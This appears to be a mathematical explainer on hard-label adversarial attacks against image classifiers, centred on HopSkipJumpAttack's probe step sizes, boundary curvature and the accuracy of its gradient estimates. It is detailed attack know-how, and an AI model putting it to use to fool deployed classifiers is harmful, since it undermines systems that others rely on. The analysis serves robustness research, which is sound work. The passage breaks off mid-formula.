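# Boundary curvature and step size in hard-label attacks on classifiers

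## What does a hard-label attack see, and where does a step size come in?

In a hard-label attack, the attacker can see only the class that a classifier assigns to each input, and searches for an input that the classifier gets wrong close to one that it gets right. Many papers call this a decision-based attack. With an image classifier, the attacker might start from a picture correctly labelled "horse" and look for the smallest change to the pixels that changes the label. The change is often too small for a person to notice. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example.

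In the usual hard-label setting, described in *GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026), each query submits one input to the model and returns only the top label. The attacker has no confidence scores, gradients, weights or training data, and can make only a limited number of queries. *GuidedRay* compares attacks at budgets from 500 to 5,000 queries. A white-box attacker, by contrast, can read the whole network and compute which pixel changes raise the score of a wrong class. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a particular one, which is harder.

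Hard-label attacks are of interest partly because commercial services typically return only labels, as Khine, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*. Robustness researchers also run these attacks on their own models, whose gradients they can read, because some defences spoil the gradients without making the model any harder to fool. One such defence is defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the output probabilities of a first. In *HopSkipJumpAttack*, Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019) attacked a distilled classifier of handwritten digits, allowing no pixel to change by more than 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their label-only attack succeeded on 86% of images with 1,000 queries and on 99% with 50,000. Against an adversarially trained model (one trained on adversarial examples), it succeeded on only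 11.0% with 50,000 queries, and a standard gradient-based attack succeeded on 7.4%. The rough agreement between the two kinds of attack is some reason to think this model's robustness is real, but it isn't proof, because an attack can fail just by searching badly.

### The margin function

Behind the label stands a score for each class. Write F_c(x) for the score of class c on input x, x₀ for the original input and c₀ for its class. The margin function S is the best score among the other classes minus the score of the original class:

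S(x) = max F_c(x) − F_c₀(x), where the maximum runs over all classes c other than c₀.

If S(x) is positive, some other class has the highest score and x is adversarial. (For a targeted attack, S is the score of the target class minus the best score among the rest.) A query gives the attacker only the sign of S, φ(x), which is +1 for an adversarial input and −1 otherwise. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where S = 0, and the attacker wants the point on it nearest to x₀.

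Two derivatives of S describe the boundary around a point. The first, the gradient ∇S, lists the slope of S along each input coordinate and points in the direction in which S rises fastest. S is constant along the boundary, so the gradient there is perpendicular to the boundary. Dividing the gradient by its length gives the boundary normal, n = ∇S/‖∇S‖, a unit vector that points into the adversarial side. A white-box attacker computes n directly, while a hard-label attacker has to infer it from labels.

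The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives. For a unit vector u, the number uᵀHu says how quickly the slope in direction u changes as one moves in direction u. Together the two give the familiar approximation for a short step of length δ:

S(x + δu) ≈ S(x) + δ ∇S(x)·u + ½ δ² uᵀHu.

Theorems about these attacks usually need a bound on the last term. Chen and colleagues assume a gradient Lipschitz constant L, meaning that ‖∇S(x) − ∇S(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖ for all x and y in the region of interest. The gradient therefore changes by at most L per unit of distance. Where S has second derivatives, no eigenvalue of H exceeds L in absolute value, so the last term is at most ½Lδ².

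### From the Hessian to the curvature of the boundary

L limits how fast S bends. The curvature of the boundary, which is the zero set of S, is a different quantity, but one can derive it from H in a few lines.

Take a boundary point z and a unit vector v in the tangent plane, the flat surface that touches the boundary at z. Go a short distance s along v. The boundary will have drifted away from the tangent plane by some small height a, measured along n, so the point z + sv + an lies on the boundary and S is zero there. Put that point into the approximation above, drop the terms that are negligible for small s, and what remains is

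‖∇S‖ a + ½ s² vᵀHv = 0, so a = −½ s² vᵀHv / ‖∇S‖.

A circle of radius r drifts from its tangent line by about ½s²/r. Matching the two gives the boundary curvature in direction v:

κ(v) = vᵀHv / ‖∇S‖,

and the size of κ is one over the radius of the circle that fits the boundary best in that direction. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017), in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, use the same formula, and describe it as the curvature of the curve that appears when one slices the boundary with the plane containing n and v. *Heating up decision boundaries* (2021) starts instead from the largest sphere that touches the boundary at the point and stays on one side of it, and again takes an inverse radius.

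Fawzi and colleagues subtract the scores in the opposite order, original class minus rival, which changes the sign of the curvature but not its size. A boundary that bulges towards the original input has positive curvature under their definition and negative curvature with S as defined here.

Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, dispute the formula, arguing that projecting the Hessian onto the tangent plane gives wrong curvatures. They test the projection formula of Ben Poole and colleagues on spheres, where every curvature should be 1/r, and report an average error of 0.1 in ten dimensions at radius 1. Their other entries for it also equal 1/(dr) in d dimensions. A correct projection gives the same error, because the projected matrix has d eigenvalues, of which d − 1 equal 1/r and one, belonging to the normal direction, is zero.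 Counting that zero as a failed curvature and averaging over all d gives 1/(dr). Paiton and colleagues' own derivation includes the same ratio of Hessian to gradient length, so the formula stands. The projection must, however, use the unit normal, P = I − nnᵀ. Fawzi and colleagues print the raw gradient in place of n, which is right only when the gradient has length 1.

A large Hessian therefore need not mean a strongly curved boundary. Multiplying S by 100 makes every entry of H and the gradient 100 times larger, but it doesn't move the boundary. Similarly, S(x, y) = e^(10y) − 1 has a second derivative of 100 in the y direction and a gradient of length 10 on the boundary, yet the boundary is the straight line y = 0, because S bends only in the direction perpendicular to it. In general, |κ| is at most L/‖∇S‖ and can be far smaller. Papers do not always distinguish the Hessian from boundary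 curvature, sometimes on purpose. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018) uses the plain Hessian and skips the projection to save computation.

### One round of HopSkipJumpAttack

The precursor of these methods, Boundary Attack by Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2018), took a random walk along the boundary and threw away every proposal that landed on the wrong side. HopSkipJumpAttack makes use of those failures. After 1,000 queries against a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images in ten classes, Chen and colleagues report a median distance of 0.56 from the original for their attack and 2.78 for Boundary Attack. (Distance here is Euclidean, the square root of the summed squared pixel changes.)

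The attack must start from an adversarial input, which can be far from the original. In the untargeted case, Chen and colleagues find one by blending the original with random noise and raising the share of noise until the label changes. Each round then goes as follows.

The attack first runs a binary search along the straight line between the adversarial input and the original. It queries the midpoint, keeps the half whose two ends still have different answers, and repeats until the remaining piece is a small fraction θ of the whole segment. It takes the adversarial end of that piece as the current point x, which lies almost on the boundary. The remaining distance from x to the boundary is the boundary offset h.

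Next come the probes. The attack draws B random unit vectors u₁, …, u_B, all directions being equally likely, and queries the points x + δu_b. It then averages the directions, weighting each by its answer:

v = (1/B) Σ φ(x + δu_b) u_b.

The sum adds each direction that lands on the adversarial side and subtracts each one that lands on the other side. If the boundary is flat and x sits exactly on it, every term then points partly towards the adversarial side. The sideways parts point in all directions and tend to cancel, so the average points roughly along n.

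In practice x sits slightly inside the adversarial region, so +1 tends to turn up more often than −1. The final version of the estimate corrects for this by subtracting the mean answer φ̄ from each answer first:

v = (1/(B − 1)) Σ (φ(x + δu_b) − φ̄) u_b.

The attack then scales v to unit length and moves a distance ξ along it. In round t it first tries ξ equal to the current distance from the original divided by √t, then halves ξ until the new point is adversarial. The new point is usually further from the original, but the next binary search pulls it back and can meet the boundary at a nearer place than before. Once the line from the original to x is parallel to n, the attack can gain nothing more locally. Chen and colleagues prove that the procedure converges to such a point when it has the exact gradient and ξ shrinks at a suitable rate, though that point need not be the nearest one overall.

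Most of the queries are probes. Chen and colleagues use 100√t probes in round t, or about 840 over the first five rounds. A binary search on a CIFAR-10 image takes about 18 queries at their setting of θ. So 1,000 queries allow about five rounds, and an attacker who wastes probes on misleading answers has few chances to recover.

Khine and colleagues later reused the original attack's averaging step, computing the same weighted sum with Gaussian random vectors inside the compressed representation of an autoencoder. Another family of attacks skips the averaging and measures the distance from the original input to the boundary along a chosen ray.

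### Three lengths, and what the probe step does

In this literature, "step size" can refer to different lengths. Chen and colleagues use it for ξ, the length of the move, while Khine and colleagues use "sampling step size" for the length of a probe. The binary search also has a tolerance, which Chen and colleagues state as a fraction of the segment's length, so one has to multiply it by that length before comparing it with the other two. The table gives HopSkipJumpAttack's settings for Euclidean distance, using as an example a CIFAR-10 image (d = 3,072 input values) in round 4, at a distance of 1 from the original.

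| Length | What it controls | Setting | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update step ξ | How far the attack moves along its estimated direction | Distance to the original ÷ √t, then halved as needed | 0.5 at most |
| Probe step δ | How far from the current point each probe lands | Distance to the original ÷ d | 0.00033 |
| Search tolerance | The largest boundary offset h that binary search can leave | Distance to the original × θ, with θ = d^(−3/2) | 0.0000059 |

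Here the update step is about 1,500 times the probe step, which is about 55 times the tolerance. The halving rule corrects an update step that is too long, because the attack can check whether the new point is adversarial. It has no similar check for a bad probe step, because a probe always returns +1 or −1 and the attack cannot tell whether that answer is wrong.

A two-dimensional example is enough to show how a wrong answer arises. The current point is at the origin, exactly on the boundary, with the adversarial side above it and the normal pointing straight up. A probe is sent one unit to the right and 0.1 up. Its direction is slightly towards the adversarial side, so the right answer is +1. If the boundary is the horizontal axis, the probe lands above it and the answer is +1.

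Now bend the boundary into a circle of radius 2 that rests on the origin, with the adversarial region inside. The normal at the origin still points straight up, and the probe is the same. But one unit to the right the circle has already climbed to 0.27, so the probe lands underneath it, outside the adversarial region, and the answer is −1. The average duly reverses the direction and adds an arrow that leans away from the adversarial side. (Had the boundary curved downwards instead, the errors would fall on probes that lean slightly down.)

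A probe a tenth as long in the same direction goes 0.1 to the right and 0.01 up. At that point the circle has risen only 0.0025, because its height grows with the square of the distance, so the answer is +1 again. A steeper probe would also have returned +1 at full length, since one unit right and 0.5 up is well inside the circle. Whether an answer misleads therefore depends on the probe's length and the angle at which it leaves the boundary, as well as on the curvature.

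## When does curvature give a single probe the wrong sign?

Suppose that binary search has worked perfectly and the current point x lies exactly on the boundary, so that S(x) = 0. (A real search leaves a small offset, which causes errors of its own.) For a probe of length δ in the unit direction u, Taylor's theorem then gives

S(x + δu) = δ ∇S(x)·u + ½ δ² uᵀH(x′)u,

where x′ is some point on the segment between x and the probe. Because H is taken at x′ and not at x, this is an exact equation. The first term is the slope along u multiplied by the distance travelled, and its sign is the answer the attacker needs. The second term comes from the bending of S. The label shows only the sign of the sum, so the answer is wrong when the second term has the opposite sign to the first and is larger.

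Chen and colleagues bound the second term with the gradient Lipschitz constant. Its size is at most ½Lδ², so the first term is certain to decide the sign if

|∇S(x)·u| > ½Lδ.

It helps to divide both sides by the length of the gradient. The condition becomes

|n·u| > τ, where τ = Lδ / (2‖∇S(x)‖).

Here n·u is the cosine of the angle between the probe and the boundary normal, so it is close to zero when the probe runs almost parallel to the boundary. If the probe directions are drawn as points on a sphere with n at the north pole, the directions that fail the condition form a strip around the equator, called the uncertain band. Every probe north of the band correctly returns +1, and every probe south of it correctly returns −1. The argument does not guarantee the right answer for probes inside the band, although many of their answers are still correct.

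The first term shrinks in proportion to δ and the second in proportion to δ², so halving the probe step halves the width of the band.

### The same condition in other settings

Researchers who study optimisation by comparisons have found the same threshold. Their algorithms use only which of two points has the higher function value. In *Gradient Testing and Estimation by Comparisons*, Tao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prove that when two points are 2Δ/L apart, the slope at the first towards the second is at least −Δ if the second is higher and at most Δ if it is lower. Setting δ = 2Δ/L gives Δ = ½Lδ. A hard-label probe from the boundary is such a comparison, with a value of zero at the first point.

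Tao and colleagues also have to assume that the gradient is no shorter than some known length γ. If it could be arbitrarily short, τ could be arbitrarily large at any fixed step. *Near-Optimal Smooth Convex Optimization with a Comparison Oracle* (2026) makes a similar assumption and uses it to choose steps small enough that the error doesn't change any sign that affects the result. Someone attacking a commercial classifier knows neither L nor the length of the gradient.

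One can also drop S altogether and work with the shape of the boundary. Scheinberg and Xiong (2026), in *Function-free Optimization via Comparison Oracles*, place a ball on each side of the surface, both touching it at x, and let r be the largest radius at which each ball stays entirely on its own side. In the terms used here, the ball on the adversarial side has its centre at x + rn. The squared distance from that centre to the probe is

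‖δu − rn‖² = r² + δ² − 2δr n·u,

which is less than r² exactly when n·u > δ/(2r). Such a probe lands inside the ball and must be adversarial. The ball on the other side gives the matching result for probes that lean the other way, so the uncertain band now has half-width δ/(2r).

Scheinberg and Xiong prove that r is at least ‖∇S‖/L, so their band is never wider than the one from Taylor's theorem, and it can be much narrower. For e^(10y) − 1, the earlier example of a curved function with a straight boundary, the Taylor argument gives a half-width of at least 5δ. But Scheinberg and Xiong's band disappears, because balls of any radius fit against a straight line.

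Their radius depends on the whole surface, not only on the part near x. If the adversarial region is a flat slab of thickness 0.02, no ball of radius greater than 0.01 fits inside it, even though neither face curves. The small radius still reflects a real risk, since a probe longer than 0.02 can pass right through the slab.

The tangent-ball condition is exact for a sphere. In the earlier example, where the adversarial region was the inside of a circle of radius 2, the probe that went one unit right and 0.1 up had the wrong sign. Its length is 1.005 and its n·u is 0.10, which is below the threshold of 1.005/4 = 0.25. A probe a tenth as long in the same direction has the same n·u, but its threshold is only 0.025, so its sign is correct.

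### Why a thin band holds so many probes

A half-width of 0.005 covers directions within 0.3 degrees of the tangent plane. Even so narrow a range can matter for an image classifier, because it has thousands of input dimensions and nearly all random directions in such a space are almost parallel to the boundary. In three dimensions, only 0.5% of random directions fall within the range.

The reason is that the squares of the d components of a unit vector add up to 1. No direction is special when u is random, so each squared component averages 1/d, and that includes the component along n. For large d the distribution of n·u is close to a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√d. A typical random probe therefore leaves the tangent plane at about 1 degree for a CIFAR-10 image and about 0.15 degrees for an ImageNet image. (ImageNet is a standard collection of larger photographs.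 Chen and colleagues rescale them to 224 × 224 pixels with three colour channels, or 150,528 input values.)

Proofs in this area usually need only the 1/√d scaling, so their constants are loose. *Dueling Convex Optimization with General Preferences* (2022) shows that the average size of a random direction's component along a given unit vector is c/√d, where c is between 1/20 and 1. The normal approximation puts c at about 0.80. Tao and colleagues prove that in five or more dimensions, at least four-fifths of random directions have a component of 1/(5√d) or more. Combined with the condition on τ, their result guarantees that at least four probes in five return the right sign if the probe step is 0.4‖∇S‖/(L√d) or less.

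The probability that a random probe falls in the uncertain band is

P(|n·u| ≤ τ) ≈ 2Φ(τ√d) − 1,

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The share depends on τ√d, so a step that is safe in a low-dimensional problem can be far too long in a high-dimensional one.

As an example, let L/‖∇S‖ = 1, an illustrative value rather than a measured one, and δ = 0.01, so that τ = 0.005. For CIFAR-10, with d = 3,072, τ√d is 0.277 and about 22% of probes fall in the band. For ImageNet, τ√d is 1.94 and the share is about 95%. The share is higher only because d is larger, since the curvature and probe length are the same in both cases. Reducing δ to 0.001 lowers the shares to about 2% for CIFAR-10 and 15% for ImageNet.

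Chen and colleagues use the exact distribution instead of the normal approximation. The square of n·u follows a beta distribution with parameters ½ and (d − 1)/2, and from this they derive an upper bound on the band's probability. In the example, the bound is 22% for CIFAR-10, which agrees with the figure above, and 155% for ImageNet, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 100%. The bound uses the peak density of n·u across the whole band, which is reasonable only while the band is narrow compared with 1/√d.

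### The worst direction and the average one

The calculation so far assumes that every probe might meet the strongest curvature L allows. L has to cover the most curved direction at the most curved point of the region, and a random probe is unlikely to point in that direction.

To see what a random probe does meet, let v be the tangent direction along which it mostly travels. Near x the boundary looks like a paraboloid, as Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, describe it, with one principal curvature κᵢ for each of d − 1 perpendicular directions. The curvature in direction v is a weighted average of them:

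κ(v) = κ₁v₁² + κ₂v₂² + … .

Each weight averages about 1/d when v is random, so the average of κ(v) is about the sum of the principal curvatures (the trace of the curvature matrix) divided by d. The exact divisor for a tangent direction is d − 1, but the difference is negligible here. Fawzi and colleagues use this to estimate the average curvature from a sample of random directions, because they cannot compute all the principal curvatures on large images.

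Suppose a boundary on CIFAR-10 images has a curvature of 100 in one direction and none in any other. Its curvature matrix has one eigenvalue of 100 and 3,071 zeros, including the one for the normal. The average curvature along a probe is therefore 100/3,072, or about 0.03, and only about one probe in twenty meets a curvature above 0.13. A probe would meet the full 100 only if it pointed straight along the curved direction.

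The sign of κ(v) matters too. In the paraboloid approximation an answer is wrong only if n·u and κ(v) have opposite signs and |n·u| is less than ½δ|κ(v)|. The window for errors thus lies on one side of the tangent plane. (The entries of H that involve the normal direction are multiplied by n·u, which is tiny for these probes. They change the slope slightly, but can't reverse it while Lδ/‖∇S‖ is well below 1.) Near zero the density of n·u is about 0.4√d, so the probability of a wrong answer is roughly

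0.2 δ√d × (average size of κ(v)),

as long as the result is small.

The table applies this reasoning to three boundaries with a probe step of 0.01. Each cell gives the figure for CIFAR-10 first, then ImageNet. All the figures come from the formulas above, not from tests on a trained network. The last column gives the step at which between 15% and 20% of answers would be wrong.

| Principal curvatures | Probes in the uncertain band | Probes answered wrongly | Step at which errors become common |
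|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in every direction | 22% / 95% | 11% / 47% | 1/(κ√d) = 0.018 / 0.0026 |
| 100 in one direction, 0 in the rest | 100% / 100% | 0.4% / 0.05% | √d/κ = 0.55 / 3.9 |
| +1 in half the directions, −1 in the other half | 22% / 95% | 0.2% / 0.2% | 1/κ = 1 / 1 |

When the boundary curves equally in every direction, the worst case and the average case coincide, and the band overstates the errors only by a factor of two. On ImageNet nearly half of the answers are wrong, which is close to chance. About 97% of the probes land outside the sphere, so they return −1 if the adversarial region is the inside of the sphere and +1 if it is the outside. An attacker who sees a large majority of +1 answers can't tell from the count alone whether the boundary curves away or the current point lies too far inside the adversarial region.

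When the boundary curves in only one direction, the band covers practically every probe, so the worst-case theorem guarantees nothing. Yet more than 99% of the answers are right. Accuracy rises with the dimension, because a smaller share of a random probe's length lies along the curved direction.

The saddle in the last row has an average curvature of zero, which would suggest no errors at all. But the cancellation is not perfect for any particular probe. The positive and negative contributions leave a remainder of typical size κ√(2/d), sometimes positive and sometimes negative. This remainder shrinks with dimension at the same rate as n·u does, and so the share of wrong answers is the same on both datasets. To allow for both effects, one can use the root mean square of κ(v), which for large d is approximately

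√((Σκᵢ)² + 2Σκᵢ²) / d.

The first sum vanishes for a perfect saddle, while the second does not.

### What this implies for the probe step

Sign errors become common once ½δ|κ(v)| is comparable to 1/√d, the typical size of n·u. If the boundary has the same curvature κ in every direction, the limit on δ is about 1/(κ√d). If only k directions curve, all with the same sign, the average curvature along a random probe is kκ/d and the limit rises to about √d/(kκ). For CIFAR-10, the limit is about 0.055 when ten directions have curvature 100, compared with about 0.00018 when every direction does.

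The larger limits are less reliable because a paraboloid no longer describes the boundary well at those distances. A probe of length √d/κ moves about 1/κ along each direction, which in a curved direction equals the radius of curvature. The limit of 3.9 in the table therefore shows only that curvature in one direction hardly constrains the step, and it is not a recommended setting.

These results also assume that probes are equally likely to point in any direction. If an attack draws its probes from a chosen subspace, the relevant curvature is the average over that subspace, which can be much higher than the average over all directions. Paiton and colleagues found larger curvatures in subspaces built from adversarial directions than in random ones. They also found both positive and negative curvatures at every boundary point they measured, and Fawzi and colleagues found that most principal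 curvatures are close to zero. Trained networks therefore probably resemble the last two rows of the table more than the first.

HopSkipJumpAttack's probe step is well under the limits in the table. For a CIFAR-10 image at distance 1, the step is 0.00033. At a curvature of 1 in every direction, about 0.7% of the probes would fall in the uncertain band, and half of those would get the wrong answer. On ImageNet, Chen and colleagues report a median distance of 9.75 after 1,000 untargeted queries. Dividing by d gives a step of 0.000065, and about 1% of the probes would fall in the band at the same curvature. The curvature would have to reach about 55 in every direction for CIFAR-10, or about 40 for ImageNet, before a fifth of the answers were wrong.

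At the nearest boundary point, which the attack is trying to reach, part of this protection doesn't depend on the curvature. Let D be the distance from the original input to that point. The ball of radius D around the original contains no adversarial inputs, because otherwise there would be a nearer boundary point. It also touches the boundary at x, so it serves as the tangent ball on the original's side. Paiton and colleagues note the same constraint, that curvature of one sign cannot have a radius smaller than D at this point. Any probe that leans towards the original by more than δ/(2D) therefore correctly returns −1. With δ = D/d, wrong answers among the probes that lean towards the original make up at most 0.2/√d of all probes, or about 0.4% for CIFAR-10. Probes that lean away from the original have no such guarantee, because there is no similar limit on how narrow or sharply curved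 the adversarial region can be.

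## How accurate is the direction obtained by averaging many probes?

The accuracy of the estimate depends on the angle between the averaged vector v and the true normal n, which papers usually report as a cosine similarity. A single wrong answer has little effect on an average of a hundred answers. Curvature affects the expected estimate E[v], the average that an attacker with unlimited probes would obtain. With limited probes, the estimate also contains sampling noise, because the components perpendicular to n don't fully cancel across a few hundred random directions. The best-known theorem on the subject deals only with E[v].

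### HopSkipJumpAttack's guarantee

For a current point exactly on the boundary, Chen and colleagues prove in their Theorem 2 that

cos(E[v], ∇S) ≥ 1 − 9L²δ²d² / (8‖∇S‖²).

The right-hand side tends to 1 as δ shrinks, so with short enough probes the expected estimate points along the gradient.

The proof divides the sphere of probe directions into the uncertain band |n·u| ≤ τ, where τ = Lδ/(2‖∇S‖), and the caps above and below it, where every answer is correct. If every answer in the band were also correct, each probe would contribute |n·u| along the normal, the components perpendicular to n would cancel by symmetry, and E[v] would equal a·n, where a is the average of |n·u|. Only wrong answers in the band can move E[v] away from a·n. Chen and colleagues assume nothing about the answers there. They bound the distance between E[v] and a·n by 3p, where p is the probability that a probe falls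 in the band, and conclude that the cosine is at least 1 − ½(3p/a)².

The last step replaces p and a with known quantities. Both contain the normalising constant of the beta distribution, which cancels in the ratio and leaves p/a ≤ τ(d − 1). Substituting this bound and rounding d − 1 up to d gives the theorem.

The proof has a small, fixable gap. A vector within a distance e·a of a·n can have a cosine with n as low as √(1 − e²), slightly below the 1 − ½e² that the proof uses. But the proof also uses a distance of 3p where 2p is enough, because a wrong answer replaces u with −u and so moves that probe's contribution by 2. With 2p and √(1 − e²), the result is still above the published bound wherever that bound is positive.

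The guarantee is weak at the attack's own settings. With δ = D/d, where D is the distance to the original input, the dimension cancels and the bound becomes

1 − (9/8)(LD/‖∇S‖)².

The theorem's lower bound on the cosine falls to zero when LD/‖∇S‖ is about 0.94, and it is at least 0.9 only when LD/‖∇S‖ is at most 0.30. For a CIFAR-10 image with D = 1 and L/‖∇S‖ = 1, the bound is only −0.125, even though fewer than 1% of the probes fall in the band.

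The weakness comes from assuming the worst case for the band. A distance of 3p would require every error to push E[v] in the same direction with its full length. But the probes in the band point in all tangent directions, and a typical one has a component of only about 1/√d along any particular direction. The proof therefore compares an error made up of full-length vectors with a signal a of only about 0.8/√d.

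### A spherical boundary

The accuracy can be calculated exactly if the adversarial region is the inside of a sphere of radius 1/κ. By the tangent-ball condition, a probe then returns +1 if and only if n·u is greater than δκ/2.

Consider all the probes that share one value of n·u. They form a ring around the normal and all get the same answer, so their sideways parts cancel. The expected estimate therefore points exactly along n, for any probe step shorter than the sphere's diameter. Only its length changes. The density of n·u is proportional to (1 − t²)^((d−3)/2), and integrating t against it from δκ/2 to 1 shows that the length shrinks by the factor

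s = (1 − δ²κ²/4)^((d−1)/2) ≈ exp(−dδ²κ²/8).

With κ = 1 and δ = 0.01, s is 0.96 for CIFAR-10 and 0.15 for ImageNet. These figures and the others for spherical, saddle-shaped and flat boundaries are calculated from the formulas, not measured on a network. On CIFAR-10, 11% of the answers are wrong but only 4% of the length is lost, because the wrong answers come from probes that run almost parallel to the boundary and contribute little along n. On ImageNet, the typical size of n·u is 0.0026, well below the 0.005 at which the answer flips, so most of the length is lost.

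HopSkipJumpAttack scales its estimate to unit length before using it. With unlimited probes, the shrinkage would therefore do no harm at all.

### Can curvature turn the estimate?

The argument for the sphere works for many other shapes. Each probe has a reflection through the normal, with the same n·u and the opposite sideways part. If the boundary is symmetric under this reflection, the classifier gives both probes the same answer and their sideways parts cancel, so E[v] again lies along n. Every paraboloid has this symmetry, including saddles and boundaries that curve in only one direction, because its height depends only on products of two sideways coordinates, which stay the same when all the sideways coordinates change sign.

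In the paraboloid approximation, the factor by which E[v] shrinks is the sphere's factor with κ replaced by κ(v), averaged over all tangent directions v. The fraction of length lost, when small, is about dδ²/8 times the mean square of κ(v). At δ = 0.01 on CIFAR-10, E[v] loses about 0.01% of its length if the boundary has curvature 100 in one direction and none in the others. It loses about 0.0025% if the boundary is a saddle with curvature +1 in half the directions and −1 in the other half.

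The expected direction, E[v], turns only if the boundary is asymmetric, for instance if it bends more on one side of x than on the other. The probes land on the surface of a ball of radius δ around x, and a patch of the decision boundary passes through this ball. The divergence theorem limits how far E[v] can turn, because it implies that E[v] points in the direction of the average unit normal over that patch.

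The reason is that the outward normals of any closed surface add up to zero. The surface of the adversarial part of the ball consists of the boundary patch and the part of the sphere where probes return +1. The sum of u over that part of the sphere therefore equals the sum, over the patch, of the normals pointing into the adversarial region. The probes that return −1 add up to the opposite vector, which the estimate subtracts, so the result doubles.

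We can check the factor s on a spherical boundary. The component of the summed normals along n equals the area of the patch's projection onto the tangent plane. For a sphere, this projection is a (d − 1)-dimensional disc of radius δ√(1 − δ²κ²/4), and its area contains exactly the factor s.

Within a distance δ of x the gradient changes by at most Lδ. So no normal on the patch leans away from n by more than the angle whose sine is Lδ/‖∇S‖, and neither does their average. If Lδ is less than ‖∇S‖, it follows that

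cos(E[v], ∇S) ≥ √(1 − L²δ²/‖∇S‖²).

Unlike the bound in Theorem 2, this one does not depend on the dimension. In the CIFAR-10 example where Theorem 2 gives no guarantee, the expected direction is off by at most 0.02 degrees. At δ = 0.01 it is off by at most 0.6 degrees on either dataset, although a spherical boundary removes 85% of the signal on ImageNet.

Curvature alone does not require making δ proportional to 1/d, though Chen and colleagues cite Theorem 2 as a reason to do so. The direction stays accurate while δ is small compared with ‖∇S‖/L, and the signal remains detectable while δ is below roughly 1/(κ√d), even if the boundary has curvature κ in every direction. They also cite the offset left by binary search, which is a separate problem.

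### Sampling noise

Now suppose the boundary is flat, every answer is right, and the attack averages B probes. Each contributes about √(2/(πd)) along the normal on average, and the average over B probes keeps that component. Each also contributes a sideways part of length nearly 1 in a random direction. Averaging reduces the sideways part to about 1/√B. The cosine is therefore approximately

1 / √(1 + πd/(2B)).

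Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause (2021), in *PopSkipJump*, derive the same formula, with d − 1 in place of d, as a special case of a result for classifiers that give random answers. (Their general expression contains a constant α², which equals 2/π for a flat boundary and reliable answers. One line of their appendix prints α instead of its square.)

With 100 probes, the size of HopSkipJumpAttack's first batch, the cosine between the averaged direction and the true normal is 0.14 for CIFAR-10 (82 degrees) and 0.02 for ImageNet (89 degrees). A cosine of 0.5 would take about 1,600 probes for CIFAR-10 and 79,000 for ImageNet. A cosine of 0.9 would take about 21,000 for CIFAR-10 and a million for ImageNet.

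Most of this loss comes from the number of dimensions, not from the attacker seeing only labels. For an attack that can see scores, *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior* (2019) approximates the cosine after q queries as √(q/(d + q − 1)), which is 0.18 for 100 queries on CIFAR-10. When q is much smaller than d, an attack that sees only the sign of each answer needs π/2 times as many probes, or 57% more, to reach the same cosine.

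At HopSkipJumpAttack's usual probe step, curvature adds little to the error in the estimated direction. For a CIFAR-10 image at distance 1 and a spherical boundary with κ = 1, curvature removes about 0.004% of the signal. With 100 probes, sampling noise alone keeps the cosine between the estimated and true directions 86% below its ideal value.

With longer probes, curvature shortens the signal by the factor s but does not change the noise, so the cosine becomes 1/√(1 + πd/(2Bs²)). The attack then needs 1/s² times as many probes to match its accuracy on a flat boundary. With κ = 1 and δ = 0.01, it needs 8% more probes for CIFAR-10 and 43 times as many for ImageNet.

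### Subtracting the mean answer

HopSkipJumpAttack can avoid most of that 43-fold increase by subtracting the mean answer φ̄ from each answer before averaging, a step called the baseline.

In the ImageNet example, about 97% of the answers are −1, so the uncorrected average consists mostly of negated random directions. Subtracting φ̄ gives the common answer a small weight and the rare one a large weight. If ū₊ is the mean direction of the probes that returned +1 and ū₋ is the mean direction of those that returned −1, the corrected estimate points along ū₊ − ū₋. If all the answers in a batch agree, the estimate is zero, which is reasonable because the batch has no probes from the other side to compare with.

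The correction reduces the noise without changing the expected estimate. Answers of ±1 with mean m have an average square of 1, and subtracting m lowers this to 1 − m². The number of probes needed therefore falls from 1/s² to (1 − m²)/s² times the flat-boundary number. The table shows both multiples for spherical boundaries with κ = 1.

| Dataset and probe step | Answers wrong | Signal left | Probes needed without baseline | Probes needed with baseline |
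|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.01 | 11% | 96% | 1.08× | 1.03× |
| CIFAR-10, 0.05 | 42% | 38% | 6.8× | 2.1× |
| ImageNet, 0.001 | 8% | 98% | 1.04× | 1.01× |
| ImageNet, 0.01 | 47% | 15% | 43× | 4.4× |

These multiples apply to batches large enough to contain both answers. In the last row, a batch of 100 probes averages fewer than three +1 answers, and about 7% of batches have none.

The baseline helps only when the answers are unbalanced. On a perfect saddle, the positive and negative curvatures produce equal numbers of the two kinds of error, so m is zero and subtracting it has no effect.

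In their Theorem 3, Chen and colleagues state that the baseline lowers the variance of the estimate to less than 1 − ψ times its former value, where

ψ = 2(2B·E[φ]² − 1) / (σ²(B − 1)) − (2B − 1)/(B − 1)²

and σ² is the variance of a single probe's contribution, which is close to 1. For large B this makes ψ about 4m². That cannot be right for answers of ±1, because the variance would be negative whenever the mean answer was beyond ±0.5. The proof has (E[ξ] − ½)² where the theorem has E[φ]². It fits if ξ is an answer recorded as 0 or 1, since E[ξ] − ½ is then half of m and its square is a quarter of m². With that correction ψ is about m², which agrees with the direct calculation.

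The proof also shows that the baseline certainly helps when |m|, in terms of the ±1 answers, is greater than about 2/√B. For 100 probes, that means an expected split more uneven than 60 to 40.

### Bounds for a limited number of probes

Theorem 2 says nothing about how many probes an attack needs. Li, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *QEBA*, bound the expected cosine for a finite number directly. They assume that the B probes are perpendicular to one another, which makes the length of the average exactly 1/√B and simplifies the calculation. Their lemma for probes drawn from the full input space puts the expected cosine between

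(2(1 − τ²)^((d−1)/2) − 1) · c√(B/d) and c√(B/d),

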